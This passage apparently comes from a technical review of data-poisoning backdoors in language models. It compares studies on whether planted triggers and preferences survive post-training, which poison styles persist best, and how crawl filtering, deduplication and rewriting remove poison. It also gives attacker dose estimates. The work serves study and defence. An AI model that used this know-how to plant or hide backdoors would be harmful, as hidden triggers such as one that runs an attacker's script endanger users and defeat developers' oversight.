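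The same model would suit a direct test. An experimenter could start from the public checkpoint from just before midtraining and train two versions. The first would get a short stretch of poisoned documents and then clean midtraining. The second would get the same documents scattered through midtraining. Each midtraining run would take about 240 H100-hours, so three seeds of each version would take about 1,400. The developer has already released midtraining runs with three seeds, which can serve as clean controls for the second version. The first version would need its own controls with a matching stretch of clean text, because the extra steps before midtraining could change the result.

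## Post-training the poisoned model

A backdoor that survives pretraining must also survive post-training before it can affect users. Outside researchers are nearly as unable to reproduce a large developer's post-training as its pretraining, so they run shortened versions, ranging from a few dozen corrective examples to a full sequence of SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning.

Two quantities determine what reaches the user. One is how strongly the model learned the behaviour in pretraining. The other is retention, the poison's effect after a later training stage divided by its effect before that stage:

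final effect = effect after pretraining × retention

An experimenter who tests only the finished model can't separate how well it learned the poisoned behaviour in pretraining from how much of that behaviour survived post-training. If a large model scores higher than a small one, it may have learned the behaviour better or kept more of it.

### Training against the behaviour itself

Souly and colleagues ran the shortest version of post-training, which they call simulated alignment. In their language-switching backdoor, German answers represented harmful ones, so they simulated safety training by teaching the model to answer in English. For this they assembled 2,000 German questions with English answers.

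The experiment began with two versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, one fine-tuned with 90 poisoned examples out of 10,000 and the other with 180. Between 50 and 100 corrective examples greatly weakened the backdoor. With at least 100, the attack success rate was below 30%, though it didn't reach zero. Undoing most of the backdoor therefore took about as many examples as implanting it.

The poisoned Pythia model could not yet follow instructions, so the team first fine-tuned it for 813 steps on 52,000 examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and then for another 250 steps on the corrective examples. ASR fell almost to zero, even when they skipped the Alpaca stage.

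These conditions are very favourable to the developer, who knows which behaviour to train against. A developer who doesn't know about a German backdoor has no reason to teach the model to avoid German, and a multilingual assistant should answer German questions in German. Training on the same number of English questions with English answers would be a useful control, because it would show how much of the drop comes from training against the behaviour and how much from further training of any kind.

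The backdoors may also have been unusually easy to remove. Souly and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's fine-tuning service changes relatively few weights, which would confine the GPT-3.5-turbo backdoor to a small part of the model. The Pythia backdoor came from a short resumed training run. The team did not post-train any of the 72 models they trained from scratch, so the finding that 250 documents are enough applies only to base models. They acknowledge they have not demonstrated an attack that persists through realistic post-training.

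### SFT on ordinary conversations

A developer's SFT data normally has nothing to do with the poison. Graf and colleagues tested this case with a planted preference for one brand over a rival. They trained a separate model for each of three brand pairs. After pretraining, they fine-tuned every model for two epochs (passes through the data) on the chat and safety parts of Dolci, the SFT dataset of the open model OLMo 3.

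At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, base models of all five sizes shifted 19 to 21 percentage points towards the attacker's brand compared with clean models. After SFT, the shift was 7.4 points at 65 million parameters and 2.6 at 1.3 billion. The next table gives retention, the share of the shift that remained after SFT, calculated from the published shifts.

| Parameters | Retention at 0.001% poison | At 0.01% | At 0.1% |
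|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 60% | 58% | 40% |
| 150 million | 66% | 33% | 28% |
| 260 million | 65% | 19% | 25% |
| 709 million | 14% | 15% | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 21% | 18% | 14% |

Graf and colleagues highlight the last column, where retention falls from about 40% to under 15%. Retention is also much lower in the two largest models at the other poisoning rates. SFT also nearly erased the added effect of more poison. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a hundred times as much poison raised the remaining shift only from 2.3 points to 2.6.

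The individual figures are imprecise because each score comes from only 60 test items. If each item counts for one brand or the other, a single item moves the score by 1.7 points, and the shifts left in the two largest models amount to two items or fewer. The case for a trend rests on the same pattern appearing when the team formatted the poison with plain question-and-answer labels and with no labels at all. In both formats, the shift after SFT was 8 to 9 points in the smallest model and no more than about 2 in the largest.

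Measured retention also depends on the prompt format. Graf and colleagues tested each base model in the format of its own poison, but tested the fine-tuned models in the chat template. Some of the apparent loss could therefore be a preference that the model still has in the poison's format but doesn't show in the chat template. Testing the fine-tuned models in both formats would distinguish this from real loss, with very little extra work.

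This pipeline has no preference training or RL, and the behaviour has no trigger.

### SFT followed by preference training

In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues became the first to post-train models that had been poisoned in pretraining. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and implanted each of four behaviours at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. For SFT, they combined OpenAssistant, a collection of helpful conversations, with the safer answers from HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired answers to sensitive requests. They then ran DPO on the same two datasets. They used a safety classifier to remove HH-RLHF answers that were labelled as preferred but were unsafe.

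Three of the four behaviours persisted:

- **Gibberish.** After both stages, the trigger produced gibberish on up to 100% of prompts. Without it, poisoned and clean models wrote gibberish equally rarely. At a tenth of the poisoning rate the results were similar, and the backdoor still clearly worked at a hundredth.
- **Repeating private instructions.** The team compared the trigger with a handwritten prompt designed to make a clean model reveal its instructions. The trigger revealed more in models above 1 billion parameters and slightly less in the smallest. Its advantage grew as the attacker took more samples.
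- **Altered preferences.** Finished models favoured the attacker's choice more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. In one sample, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote that Texas is smaller than California and made up areas to match.

The fourth behaviour, complying with harmful requests, did not measurably persist. Safety classifier results showed no consistent difference between poisoned and clean models when the trigger followed a harmful request.

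Zhang and colleagues use a weak standard for persistence, counting an attack as persistent if the post-trained model differs measurably from a clean one. They have only sample outputs from before post-training, so nobody can calculate from their results how much of an attack's effect survived. The gibberish attack still worked on nearly every prompt, so post-training can't have weakened it much, but SFT and DPO could have removed half of the preference shift without the results showing it.

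### Why harmful compliance failed

In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues contrast this failure with *Sleeper Agents*, where backdoors implanted by fine-tuning survived safety training. The contrast is weaker than it looks because *Sleeper Agents* used a more capable model, a great deal of malicious data, and backdoors that did different things. Souly and colleagues also point out that SFT was the most effective defence tested in *Sleeper Agents*, especially on smaller models. A backdoor that SFT removes from a model of at most 7 billion parameters fits that pattern.

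Zhang and colleagues suggest another explanation in the introduction to the 2025 conference version. The model may be unable to learn to chat coherently from the few conversations in the poison, and harmful compliance may take more examples to learn than the other behaviours. If so, the attack failed during pretraining and left little for safety training to remove. But in one sample in the earlier version, the 7-billion-parameter base model starts to comply with a harmful request after the trigger, in rambling text, so it had learned at least part of the behaviour.

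Overlap between the poison and the post-training data is another possible cause. Zhang and colleagues took the harmful requests for their poison from HH-RLHF, which also supplied their safety training data, so SFT may have trained the models on the same requests again, this time with safe answers. Overlap can't be the whole explanation, though, because the backdoor that repeats private instructions survived even though its poison took user messages from OpenAssistant, which was also in the SFT data. Copying a prompt is much easier than answering a harmful request coherently, so difficulty probably matters too.

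Repeating the experiment with harmful requests from an unrelated source would remove the overlap. Saving checkpoints throughout SFT would let an experimenter test whether the trigger ever makes a difference once refusals begin. This would be more informative than testing the base models on harmful requests in the poison's own chat templates, with and without the trigger, because base models often comply even without it.

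### Adding reinforcement learning and tools

The longest published pipeline is that of Hu and colleagues, who in October 2026 turned poisoned models into command-line agents. They used the architectures of the open Qwen3 models at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained from random weights. Post-training had three stages:

1. SFT on about 144,000 examples. Roughly half taught terminal commands and coding, and the rest were general conversations and safe answers from HH-RLHF.
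2. DPO on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers.
3. RL on 200 short shell tasks that a program can check. The method, GRPO, samples several answers to each task and reinforces those that score better than the others.

The poisoned model is meant to respond to a trigger with a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. One trigger is a file path containing a company's name, which can occur naturally in a user's request. The other is a string of rare characters that the attacker has to place in something the agent reads. The table gives Pass@32 after each stage at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, averaged over three seeds.

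| Trigger | Parameters | Pretraining | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

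The file-path backdoor doesn't depend on particular paths. In the 4-billion-parameter models after SFT, paths that had appeared in the poison gave 92.2%, and new ones gave 92.0%.

Testing only the base models would have missed most of this. The 30.2% average for the 4-billion-parameter base models is misleading, because one seed scored 85.0% and the other two scored about 1% and 4%. After post-training, all three scored at least 87.9%. A low score before SFT therefore didn't mean the backdoor was weak. It mostly reflected the unfamiliar chat template in the test prompts.

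For the same reason, retention from pretraining to the finished agent means little here, and would be about 300% for the file-path trigger at 4 billion parameters. The stages after SFT are easier to compare because they all use the same template. From SFT to the end of RL, the file-path models kept 92% to 101% of their Pass@32, and the rare-string models kept 59% to 80%.

### How much training each stage involves

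DPO hardly changed any of these results, but the stage was very small, so this does not show that preference training is ineffective against backdoors. If forgetting depends mainly on the learning rate summed over all steps, as the batch-size experiments described earlier suggest, the stages differ enormously in how much forgetting they would cause. The table estimates that sum for each stage from the published settings.

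| Stage | Updates | Peak learning rate | Sum of learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 122,000 | 0.001 | 60 |
| SFT | 11,200 | 0.00004 | 0.2 |
| DPO | 220 | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| RL | 250 | 0.00002 | 0.005 |

The RL row assumes four updates for each batch of 32 tasks, in line with the stated settings. By this measure, DPO moved the parameters about 2,000 times less than SFT did, and RL about 45 times less. The sum is only a rough guide, because different training objectives may push the parameters in more or less relevant directions. But a stage that moved the parameters so little could hardly have removed anything that SFT had left in place.

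RL still lowered Pass@32 in five of the six rows of results, by up to nearly half. It's unclear whether a longer RL stage would lower it further. None of the 200 tasks contained the trigger, and the poisoned models almost never write the malicious command without it. RL therefore had no chance to penalise the command, and any weakening was a side effect of learning something else.

### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

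All the agent results so far come from poison that states the association between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose such as a technical note. Hu and colleagues compared this with poison that demonstrates the behaviour in an imitation conversation, like the poison Zhang and colleagues used earlier.

| Trigger (4-billion-parameter agent, after RL) | Poison states the rule | Poison demonstrates the behaviour |
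|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 0.0% |

Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a pattern of response, which clean conversations in post-training can overwrite, while a stated rule teaches something more like a belief. The SFT data never contradicts that belief, so the model can act on it in a chat template that the poison never used. The idea comes from synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers change what a model believes by training it on documents that treat a claim as true.

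The comparison is not perfectly controlled. Both kinds of poison covered 10,000 topics, with one document for each combination of topic and writing style, but stated rules used 50 styles and demonstrations used 20. That makes 500,000 distinct documents for stated rules and 200,000 for demonstrations. The greater variety could explain some of the gap between 92.7% and 3.2%, but probably not all of it.

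Demonstrations worked well for gibberish in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. Half of the agents' SFT data consisted of terminal and coding tasks, the same setting as the demonstrations, while ordinary SFT data contains nothing like a gibberish reply. An experimenter who tries only one style of poison can easily conclude that a behaviour doesn't persist when it would have with a different style.

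### Much smaller doses

At 0.1%, the poison is about 500,000 documents of 200 tokens each. With 50,000 or 2,500 documents, the rare-string trigger still worked, but on only about 1% of prompts.

With 250 documents, none of the five agents that Hu and colleagues trained produced the command after SFT, DPO or RL, so 250 documents are not always enough to poison a finished model. This doesn't contradict the gibberish result of Souly and colleagues, whose 250 documents were about eight times as long.

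### Does a larger model keep more of the poison?

Hu and colleagues find that the attack works better in larger models and expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues find that larger models keep less of the poisoning's effect. Zhang and colleagues find a clear effect of size only for the backdoor that makes the model repeat private instructions, which works better in larger models. Experimenters need to know why these results differ before they can extrapolate.

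**The studies measure different quantities.** Hu and colleagues measured the final effect and suggest that larger models better retain a rare association through post-training. Their data would fit equally well if larger models had simply learned the association better in the first place. The base models' scores can't distinguish these explanations because of the unfamiliar template. Graf and colleagues measured both the effect after pretraining and how much of it survived post-training. At the highest dose, the effect after pretraining was nearly the same at every size, so the final effect declined with size because larger models retained less of it. This difference in measurement narrows the conflict but doesn't remove it, because the final effect also moves in opposite directions in the two studies.

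**The scoring rule explains little of the trend with model size.** Pass@32 can exaggerate small differences, but the trend for agents is just as clear on single attempts. With the file-path trigger, the finished agents produced the command in 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9% of samples, from the smallest model to the largest. However, an agent has to write out an exact command, while the brand test only compares two probabilities, so a small model could have learned the association and still fail to reproduce the command. It would be fairer to compare the probability that each model assigns to the command after the trigger.

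**A fixed poisoning rate does not explain why retention declined.** Graf and colleagues held the rate constant, so their larger models trained on more poison. That should have helped the preference survive. The next table compares models that trained on similar amounts of poison.

| Poison tokens | Parameters | Shift before SFT (points) | Shift after SFT (points) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
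| 260,000 | 65 million | 9.5 | 5.5 | 58% |
| 284,000 | 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 600,000 | 150 million | 16.0 | 5.3 | 33% |
| 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 21% |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 17.6 | 2.7 | 15% |

In each pair, the larger model keeps less.

**The same check weakens the trend among agents.** Hu and colleagues trained every model in their main experiment on 100 billion tokens, so the smallest was also the most over-trained. They trained a few more models with 50,000 poison documents and the rare-string trigger, each on a nearly Chinchilla-optimal amount of text for its size.

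| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoning rate | Pass@32 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The scores here do not rise steadily with model size, but each comes from a single seed, which establishes little. The middle result, 20.8%, came from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, while the three models of that size in the main experiment scored between 0.3% and 9.4% with ten times as many poison documents. The shorter run may have raised the score by diluting the poison less, or the seed may have scored high by chance. The evidence that larger models are more vulnerable comes from runs in which the amount of clean text did not grow with the model, although it normally would.

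**The ranges of model size barely overlap.** The brand experiment stopped at 1.3 billion parameters, and the agent experiment began at 0.6 billion. Retention could fall as models grow to about a billion parameters and then rise. The brand results neither support nor exclude this. Between 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, the remaining shift rose in one poison format and fell in the other two, always by less than two test items.

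**Whether post-training removes a poisoned behaviour probably depends most on the kind of behaviour.** A brand preference has no trigger, so it affects answers to the ordinary questions that SFT covers. A triggered backdoor responds to inputs that SFT almost never includes. If larger models learn more from the same SFT data, they could lose a preference faster than smaller models do but still keep a backdoor whose trigger isn't in the data.

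Two results count against this explanation. First, Zhang and colleagues also planted preferences without a trigger, and these persisted in models of up to 7 billion parameters, with no clear effect of size. They used at most 2 million poison tokens for each comparison, whereas Graf and colleagues used up to 52 million for one pair of brands in their 1.3-billion-parameter models. Second, SFT does appear to overwrite poisoning by demonstration in agents, but the largest model was still the most vulnerable to the file-path trigger, at 3.2% compared with 0.3% and 0.0% for the other two.

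The strength of SFT could explain the difference between the two preference experiments. Graf and colleagues used the same SFT learning rate for every model size. Developers often pretrain larger models at lower learning rates, and if Graf and colleagues did too, their SFT was stronger relative to pretraining for the larger models. The two teams also used different SFT datasets, so the amount of clean training may have differed.

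One experiment could test most of these explanations. An experimenter would plant a brand preference and a triggered command in the same pretraining runs, since unrelated behaviours are fairly safe to combine, and test both before and after SFT, in both the poison's own format and the chat template. Based on the run times Hu and colleagues report, three seeds at each of their three sizes would take about 9,000 H200 chip-hours, including SFT. If the preference weakened as model size increased while the backdoor strengthened, the kind of behaviour would be the cause. If both moved in the same direction, differences between the training recipes would be the more likely explanation.

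### What a real open model goes through

OLMo 3 is a convenient standard for comparison because its developers publish their recipe. Hu and colleagues modelled their pipeline on its sequence of stages, and Graf and colleagues used part of its SFT data.

| Stage | Simulated alignment | Graf and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Hu and colleagues | OLMo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | No | No | No | No | Yes |
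| SFT | Mainly corrective examples | Chat and safety data | Chat and safety data | Terminal, general and safety data | Yes |
| Preference training | No | No | Yes | Yes, safety only | Yes |
| RL | No | No | No | 200 single-step tasks | Yes, including tool use |

Every experiment omits midtraining, whose effect on poison is still unknown. Midtraining often uses many billions of tokens, so it could change a backdoor more than any of the SFT stages in the table.

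Hu and colleagues' agents also took only one step per task during RL. An agent trained on tasks with many steps sees file contents, web pages and error messages, and some of that text could contain a natural trigger. This could especially happen with the file-path trigger, because the company named in the path might well have such paths throughout its own training environments. The company's SFT examples would then pair the trigger with normal behaviour and act as accidental corrective examples, much like the German questions in simulated alignment. During RL, the agent might instead run the malicious command in the test environment, where the developer could notice it. The published experiment used public datasets and invented paths, so it tests neither case.

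Post-training is the part of the pipeline that takes the least compute to make more realistic. For the 4-billion-parameter agent, SFT took about 60 H200 chip-hours, compared with 1,700 for pretraining. An experimenter could run ten different versions of SFT on one poisoned base model with about a third of the compute needed to pretrain another. The most informative things to vary would be the length of SFT, its learning rate, and whether the data contains the trigger in harmless settings.

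## Passing the poison through filtering, deduplication and rewriting

Most training experiments so far added poison to text that had already been cleaned, so the poison itself was never filtered. Zhang and colleagues added theirs to Dolma, and Hu and colleagues added theirs to FineWeb, both public corpora.

This shortcut is reasonable when the question is what a given amount of poison does to a model. But the reported poison count then covers only documents that survive cleaning. If cleaning removes 95% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 in the final corpus has to get 5,000 into the data before cleaning. The share removed also depends on what the poison looks like, so poison for the easiest behaviour to implant may not be the most likely to survive cleaning.

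### From crawled pages to training text

Dolma 3, the corpus behind OLMo 3, is one of the best-documented recent examples. Its developers describe in *Olmo 3* (2025) how they processed 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web:

1. **Text extraction.** A program strips out the page's code and layout and keeps the readable text.
2. **Rules.** Simple tests remove pages from blocklisted addresses, very short or very long pages, and pages with too many symbols, too few letters, a lot of repetition or common spam phrases.
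3. **Language identification.** A small classifier keeps pages in English.
4. **Exact deduplication.** Only one copy of each identical page stays in.
5. **Near-duplicate removal.** Pages that differ only slightly, for instance in their headers, form a cluster, and only the most recent one stays in.
6. **Substring deduplication.** This step cuts passages of at least 500 bytes that occur repeatedly in the corpus, leaving at least one copy.
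7. **Quality scoring and sampling.** Classifiers sort the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers. The developers then leave out low tiers and repeat the best ones, up to seven times.

| After this stage | Web documents left | Removed by the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | 252.6 billion | |
| Rules and language identification | 38.8 billion | 85% |
| Exact deduplication | 12.8 billion | 67% |
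| Near-duplicate removal | 9.8 billion | 23% |
| Substring deduplication | 9.7 billion | About 1% (but 14% of the text) |
| Sampling for the main training mix | At most 3.15 billion | At least 67% |

The last stage means that a surviving poison document can still go unused, or appear in training several times.

Other pipelines differ a good deal. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the corpus that relied on rules and avoided quality classifiers. The pipeline in *PLLuM* (2025), for a family of Polish models, also removes text with high perplexity. *CuraWeb* (2026) adds semantic deduplication, which compares documents by meaning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the usual rules would remove 80–88% of the tokens in web pages about science, code and mathematics, so its pipeline uses separate rules for each field. A survival rate measured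 on one pipeline is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, even for the same poison.

### Which poison each stage tends to remove

Gibberish is the poison that filters are most likely to catch. Zhang and colleagues expect that perplexity filters may detect it, and rules about symbols could also catch random characters. They expect toxicity filters to catch some of the poison for harmful compliance, but think that poison for repeating instructions or changing beliefs would pass most filters because it is written in ordinary English. They didn't test any of these predictions. Language identification could remove documents for a backdoor that makes the model switch to German, if enough of each document is German.

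How a quality classifier would affect poison is harder to predict. The examples of good text used to train the Dolma 3 classifier include several collections of chatbot conversations, so poison that imitates a conversation might score well. But Graf and colleagues point out that labels such as "User" and "Assistant" make poison easy to filter if a developer looks for them.

None of these filters checks whether a text is true. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested the output of a service that feeds crawlers deliberately faulty code. Although 66.5% of the samples contained made-up facts, misused functions or broken logic, 93.6% passed a public pipeline for cleaning code, compared with 95.0% of real code. Only 16.4% of the text from crawler traps, which generate endless pages to waste a crawler's time, survived filtering. A trivial change in formatting raised that to 91.9%, so the filters had been rejecting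 the text because of its layout, not its content.

Near-duplicate removal is hard on documents written from a template. It compares the sets of short word sequences in two documents, A and B, using their Jaccard similarity:

J(A, B) = sequences in both / sequences in either

Suppose that two poison documents share 180 sequences and each has 20 of its own. Then J is 180/220, or 0.82. A common setting, which the Dolma 3 developers used for academic PDFs, targets pairs with a similarity of at least 0.75. If an experimenter made 500 documents from this template, deduplication could reduce them to one. (Comparing every pair would take far too long, so pipelines use MinHash, which gives each document a short list of numbers. The chance that two documents match at any position in the list equals J.)

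The published poisons vary in how well they would survive this step. Hu and colleagues' poison covers many topics and styles, which would help it survive, as would the different random tokens in each gibberish document of the 72-model experiment. Graf and colleagues' poison repeats question-and-answer pairs. If each repeat were a separate document, only 40 would remain for each brand pair. Their training doses make sense only if the repeated text is embedded in pages that otherwise differ, which is the case they studied.

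### HALFLIFE: measuring survival

HALFLIFE, the method Graf and colleagues introduced in July 2026, estimates the inclusion probability as a product of three factors:

P(included) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered)

The first factor is the share of crawled pages on which an outsider could place text. The second is the share of those pages where text extraction keeps the added text, and the third is the share of the remaining pages that pass the filters. The team studied public comments and posted nothing on real websites. They replaced existing comments in archived Common Crawl pages with poison averaging 37.5 words, then ran the pages through the extraction tool and filters used for Dolma 3.

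They found signs of a comment system on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. Extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed all the filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

(The paper's introduction gives 0.15% without explaining the difference.) At this rate, an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents through, the number that was enough for a gibberish backdoor. The table shows what happens to those attempts at each stage.

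| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawled pages | | 190,000 |
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 6,500 |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 4,600 |
| Rules | 28.8% | 1,300 |
| English filters | 40.4% | 540 |
| Quality classifier | 47.1% | 250 |

Most of the 190,000 pages have no comments, so an attacker would have to place only about 6,500 comments. But the first factor may be too high. In a separate count, only about 23% of pages with comment systems let people post without an account. If only those pages counted, the inclusion probability would fall to 0.03%, and 250 survivors would take about 820,000 attempts. Defences against automated posting, which archived pages don't show, could lower the probability further.

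More seriously, the calculation combines a threshold for one kind of poison with a survival rate for another. The comments are much shorter than the documents in the gibberish experiment, so matching the documents' total of 420,000 tokens would take about 8,400 surviving comments and more than 6 million attempts. The surviving comments were also fluent English, not gibberish.

The 5.5% also doesn't apply to poison that fills a whole document, which most training experiments use. The filters score the entire page, and a comment is usually a small part of it. When the team left the original comments in place, 7.2% of pages survived, a difference they don't consider significant. They also had a language model revise the inserted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but survival did not significantly improve. Both results suggest that the host page largely determines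 whether a comment survives the filters.

That also explains why document-level deduplication removed nothing further. Two articles with the same comment under them are still different documents. The team did not test substring deduplication, which would remove longer passages repeated across pages.

Programmatic advertisements, which outside networks insert into pages automatically, failed at the second factor. The team found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl data, because the archive stores pages before their scripts run. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that ran the scripts, about three-quarters of the slots contained an advertisement in a separate frame, whose text doesn't become part of the page. The rest contained some text, but none from advertisers. An experimenter who simply added advertising text to a clean corpus would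 have studied an attack with an inclusion probability close to zero.

### What rewriting does to poison

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. To test how rewriting affects poison, Graf and colleagues inserted the four kinds of poison from Zhang and colleagues' study into pages that had passed the quality filters. They split each page into paragraphs and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia.

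| Poison | What had to survive | Documents | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Trigger and garbled text | 257 | 1.2% |
| Repeating instructions | Word-for-word repetition | 310 | 1.0% |
| Harmful compliance | Trigger | 300 | 6.7% |
| Harmful compliance | Harmful answer | 300 | 70.0% |
| Changed beliefs | The planted claim | 300 | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning, so poison that depends on exact wording rarely survives. An attacker would need about 21,000 gibberish documents for 250 to survive rewriting, compared with about 380 documents containing a planted claim.

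The harmful-compliance rows show why an experimenter should check for the trigger and the behaviour separately. Most of the harmful answers survived, but without the trigger they can't teach the model a backdoor, though a base model may still learn from them in other ways.

Hu and colleagues' most effective poison, which states in ordinary prose that a certain kind of file path calls for a certain command, has not gone through this test. The rule might survive because it resembles a claim more than a rare string. But the path and the command both have to stay intact, and a paraphrase could easily alter either. The test would be valuable because their attack was so persistent in post-training, and it requires no model training.

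The protection from rewriting also depends on whether the developer removes the original documents, since any poison in them otherwise stays in the corpus. Dolma 3's main pretraining mix consists of natural text, while about 57% of the tokens in its 100-billion-token midtraining mix are synthetic, many of them rewritten from existing text. Rewriting can also increase a source's weight. Wikipedia makes up 0.04% of the tokens in the main mix, but questions and answers generated from Wikipedia passages make up 3% of the midtraining mix. A false claim that survived the conversion would therefore get more weight and appear late in training, though nobody has measured how often that happens.

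### Correcting the Wikipedia estimate

Wikipedia was the earlier standard example of how poison could enter a corpus. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that temporary edits could end up in the copies of Wikipedia that developers download, and estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5% of the English edition this way. Zhang and colleagues multiplied this by their figure for Wikipedia's share of the OLMo training data, 4.3%, to get their upper estimate of 0.27%. They used this to argue that their poisoning rate of 0.1% was realistic.

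The 4.3% appears to be a mistake. Soldaini and colleagues list 4.3 billion tokens from Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks, out of 3,059 billion. That is 0.14%. Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, count tokens differently and get the same share, with 3.7 billion out of 2,668 billion. The corrected estimate is

0.065 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.00009, or 0.009%

which is about 30 times lower. An attacker couldn't reach 0.1% through Wikipedia alone unless the developer gave it far more weight in training. The lower rates in the same study are easier to defend, and the gibberish backdoor still clearly worked at 0.001%.

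In Dolma 3, Wikipedia and Wikibooks are an even smaller part of the total, at 0.067% of documents and 0.04% of tokens. But 6.5% of the Wikipedia text in its main mix is still about 160 million tokens, nearly 400 times as many as the 250 gibberish documents contained. If the absolute amount of poison is what matters, the smaller share makes little difference to the danger. The age of the data matters more, because Dolma 3 uses a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023 and later edits could not have entered by that route.

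Graf and colleagues argue that comments could affect more documents than all of Wikipedia, based on a comparison of their 0.13% with Wikipedia's 0.067%. But the first figure is a share of crawled pages, and the second is a share of documents left after cleaning. If pages with comments survive cleaning about as often as other pages, an attacker who reached every page with comments would affect about 2.4% of the surviving documents (0.034 × 0.719). The comparison therefore understates how many documents comments could reach, though each would contain only a few dozen words of poison.

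### How good a filter would have to be

If a few hundred survivors are enough, a filter must catch nearly everything. Suppose that n poison documents reach the pipeline and 250 of them would implant the backdoor. The filter then has to remove more than

1 − 250/n

of them. That is 97.5% for 10,000 documents and 99.975% for a million. In HALFLIFE, the three filters together removed 94.5%, but mostly by discarding whole pages for reasons unrelated to the poison.

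A filter that removes half of the poison and half of the clean text halves the number of poisoned documents but leaves the poisoning rate unchanged. It therefore protects the model only if the attack's success depends on the number, and only if the developer doesn't replace the lost text by crawling more pages that also contain poison. If success depends on the rate, the filter has to remove a larger fraction of the poison than of the clean text.

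Developers may have less reason to filter heavily in future. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared common filters on the same pool of web text. The English filter left 28.2% of the tokens and the widely used DCLM-Baseline recipe left only 2.1%, yet low-quality data harmed models surprisingly little. A developer short of text could reasonably filter less, which would also let more poison through.

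The opposite is also possible, because the largest developers don't publish their pipelines. Soldaini and colleagues note that reports on proprietary models often omit even the size of the corpus. A commercial developer could remove comments entirely, compare successive copies of a page to find recent additions, or search for documents that pair an unusual string with an unusual response. Graf and colleagues suggest the first two measures and acknowledge that commercial crawlers may behave differently from Common Crawl. Their 0.13% is an estimate for one open pipeline, and the figure for a frontier model could be higher or much lower.

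There is a little direct evidence that unwanted text gets through. *Anti-AI in the Wild* traced 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl to three known sites running crawler traps or data-poisoning services. In FineWeb, it found one page from a crawler trap, far fewer than 250.

### Adding this step to a small experiment

An experimenter can include filtering without much extra computing:

1. Start from raw crawled pages, not a finished corpus.
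2. Add the poison in the form the threat model assumes, either as whole documents or as passages within existing pages. Track it with a separate identifier, since a search for the trigger would miss poison that has lost it.
3. Run the complete pipeline on the mixture. Deduplicating the poison by itself would miss overlaps with clean text.
4. Record how many poison documents remain after each stage, and how often the final mix repeats each one.
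5. Train on the result, and report the inserted count, the surviving count and the number of exposures.

The Dolma tools can apply a standard set of filters to a terabyte of text in about 122 CPU-hours. At Dolma's overall ratio of raw to finished text, a 12-billion-token corpus needs about 0.8 terabytes of raw text, which would take roughly 100 CPU-hours to filter, not counting deduplication. Training a 600-million-parameter model on that corpus takes about 34 hours on a much more expensive H100.

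A small sample of the web does distort one stage, deduplication. Most copies of a given clean page will be missing from the sample, so deduplication removes a smaller share of the clean text than it would in a full corpus. The poison documents are all present and are compared with one another as usual. Deduplication will therefore appear to remove more templated poison, relative to clean text, than it would at full scale.

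Training on whatever survives also lets the dose vary by chance. With 250 inserted documents and a survival rate of 5.5%, about 14 would remain, but the number could easily be 8 or 20, so two models with the same inserted count could receive quite different doses. It is better to measure survival separately on a large set of documents, which requires no training, and then choose the surviving count for each training run. With 10,000 test documents, a 5.5% survival rate has a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points if the documents survive independently. Documents from the same template don't, so the test set should include many templates, and the experimenter should calculate the error from the variation between templates.

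## Extrapolating to trillion-token runs

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, whereas the longest runs in the 72-model experiment used 260 billion. Predicting the threshold for a run as long as Llama 3's therefore requires extrapolating over a 58-fold increase in tokens, from an experiment in which the number of tokens grew only 22-fold.

### A bound from the 72 models

In the main series that Souly and colleagues trained, 100 poison documents failed and 250 succeeded at both 12 billion and 260 billion tokens. The threshold can therefore have grown at most 2.5-fold. Suppose that the threshold T follows a power law in the number of training tokens D:

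T = k × Dᵇ

Then b can be at most ln 2.5 / ln 21.7, or about 0.30, and the threshold at 15 trillion tokens is at most

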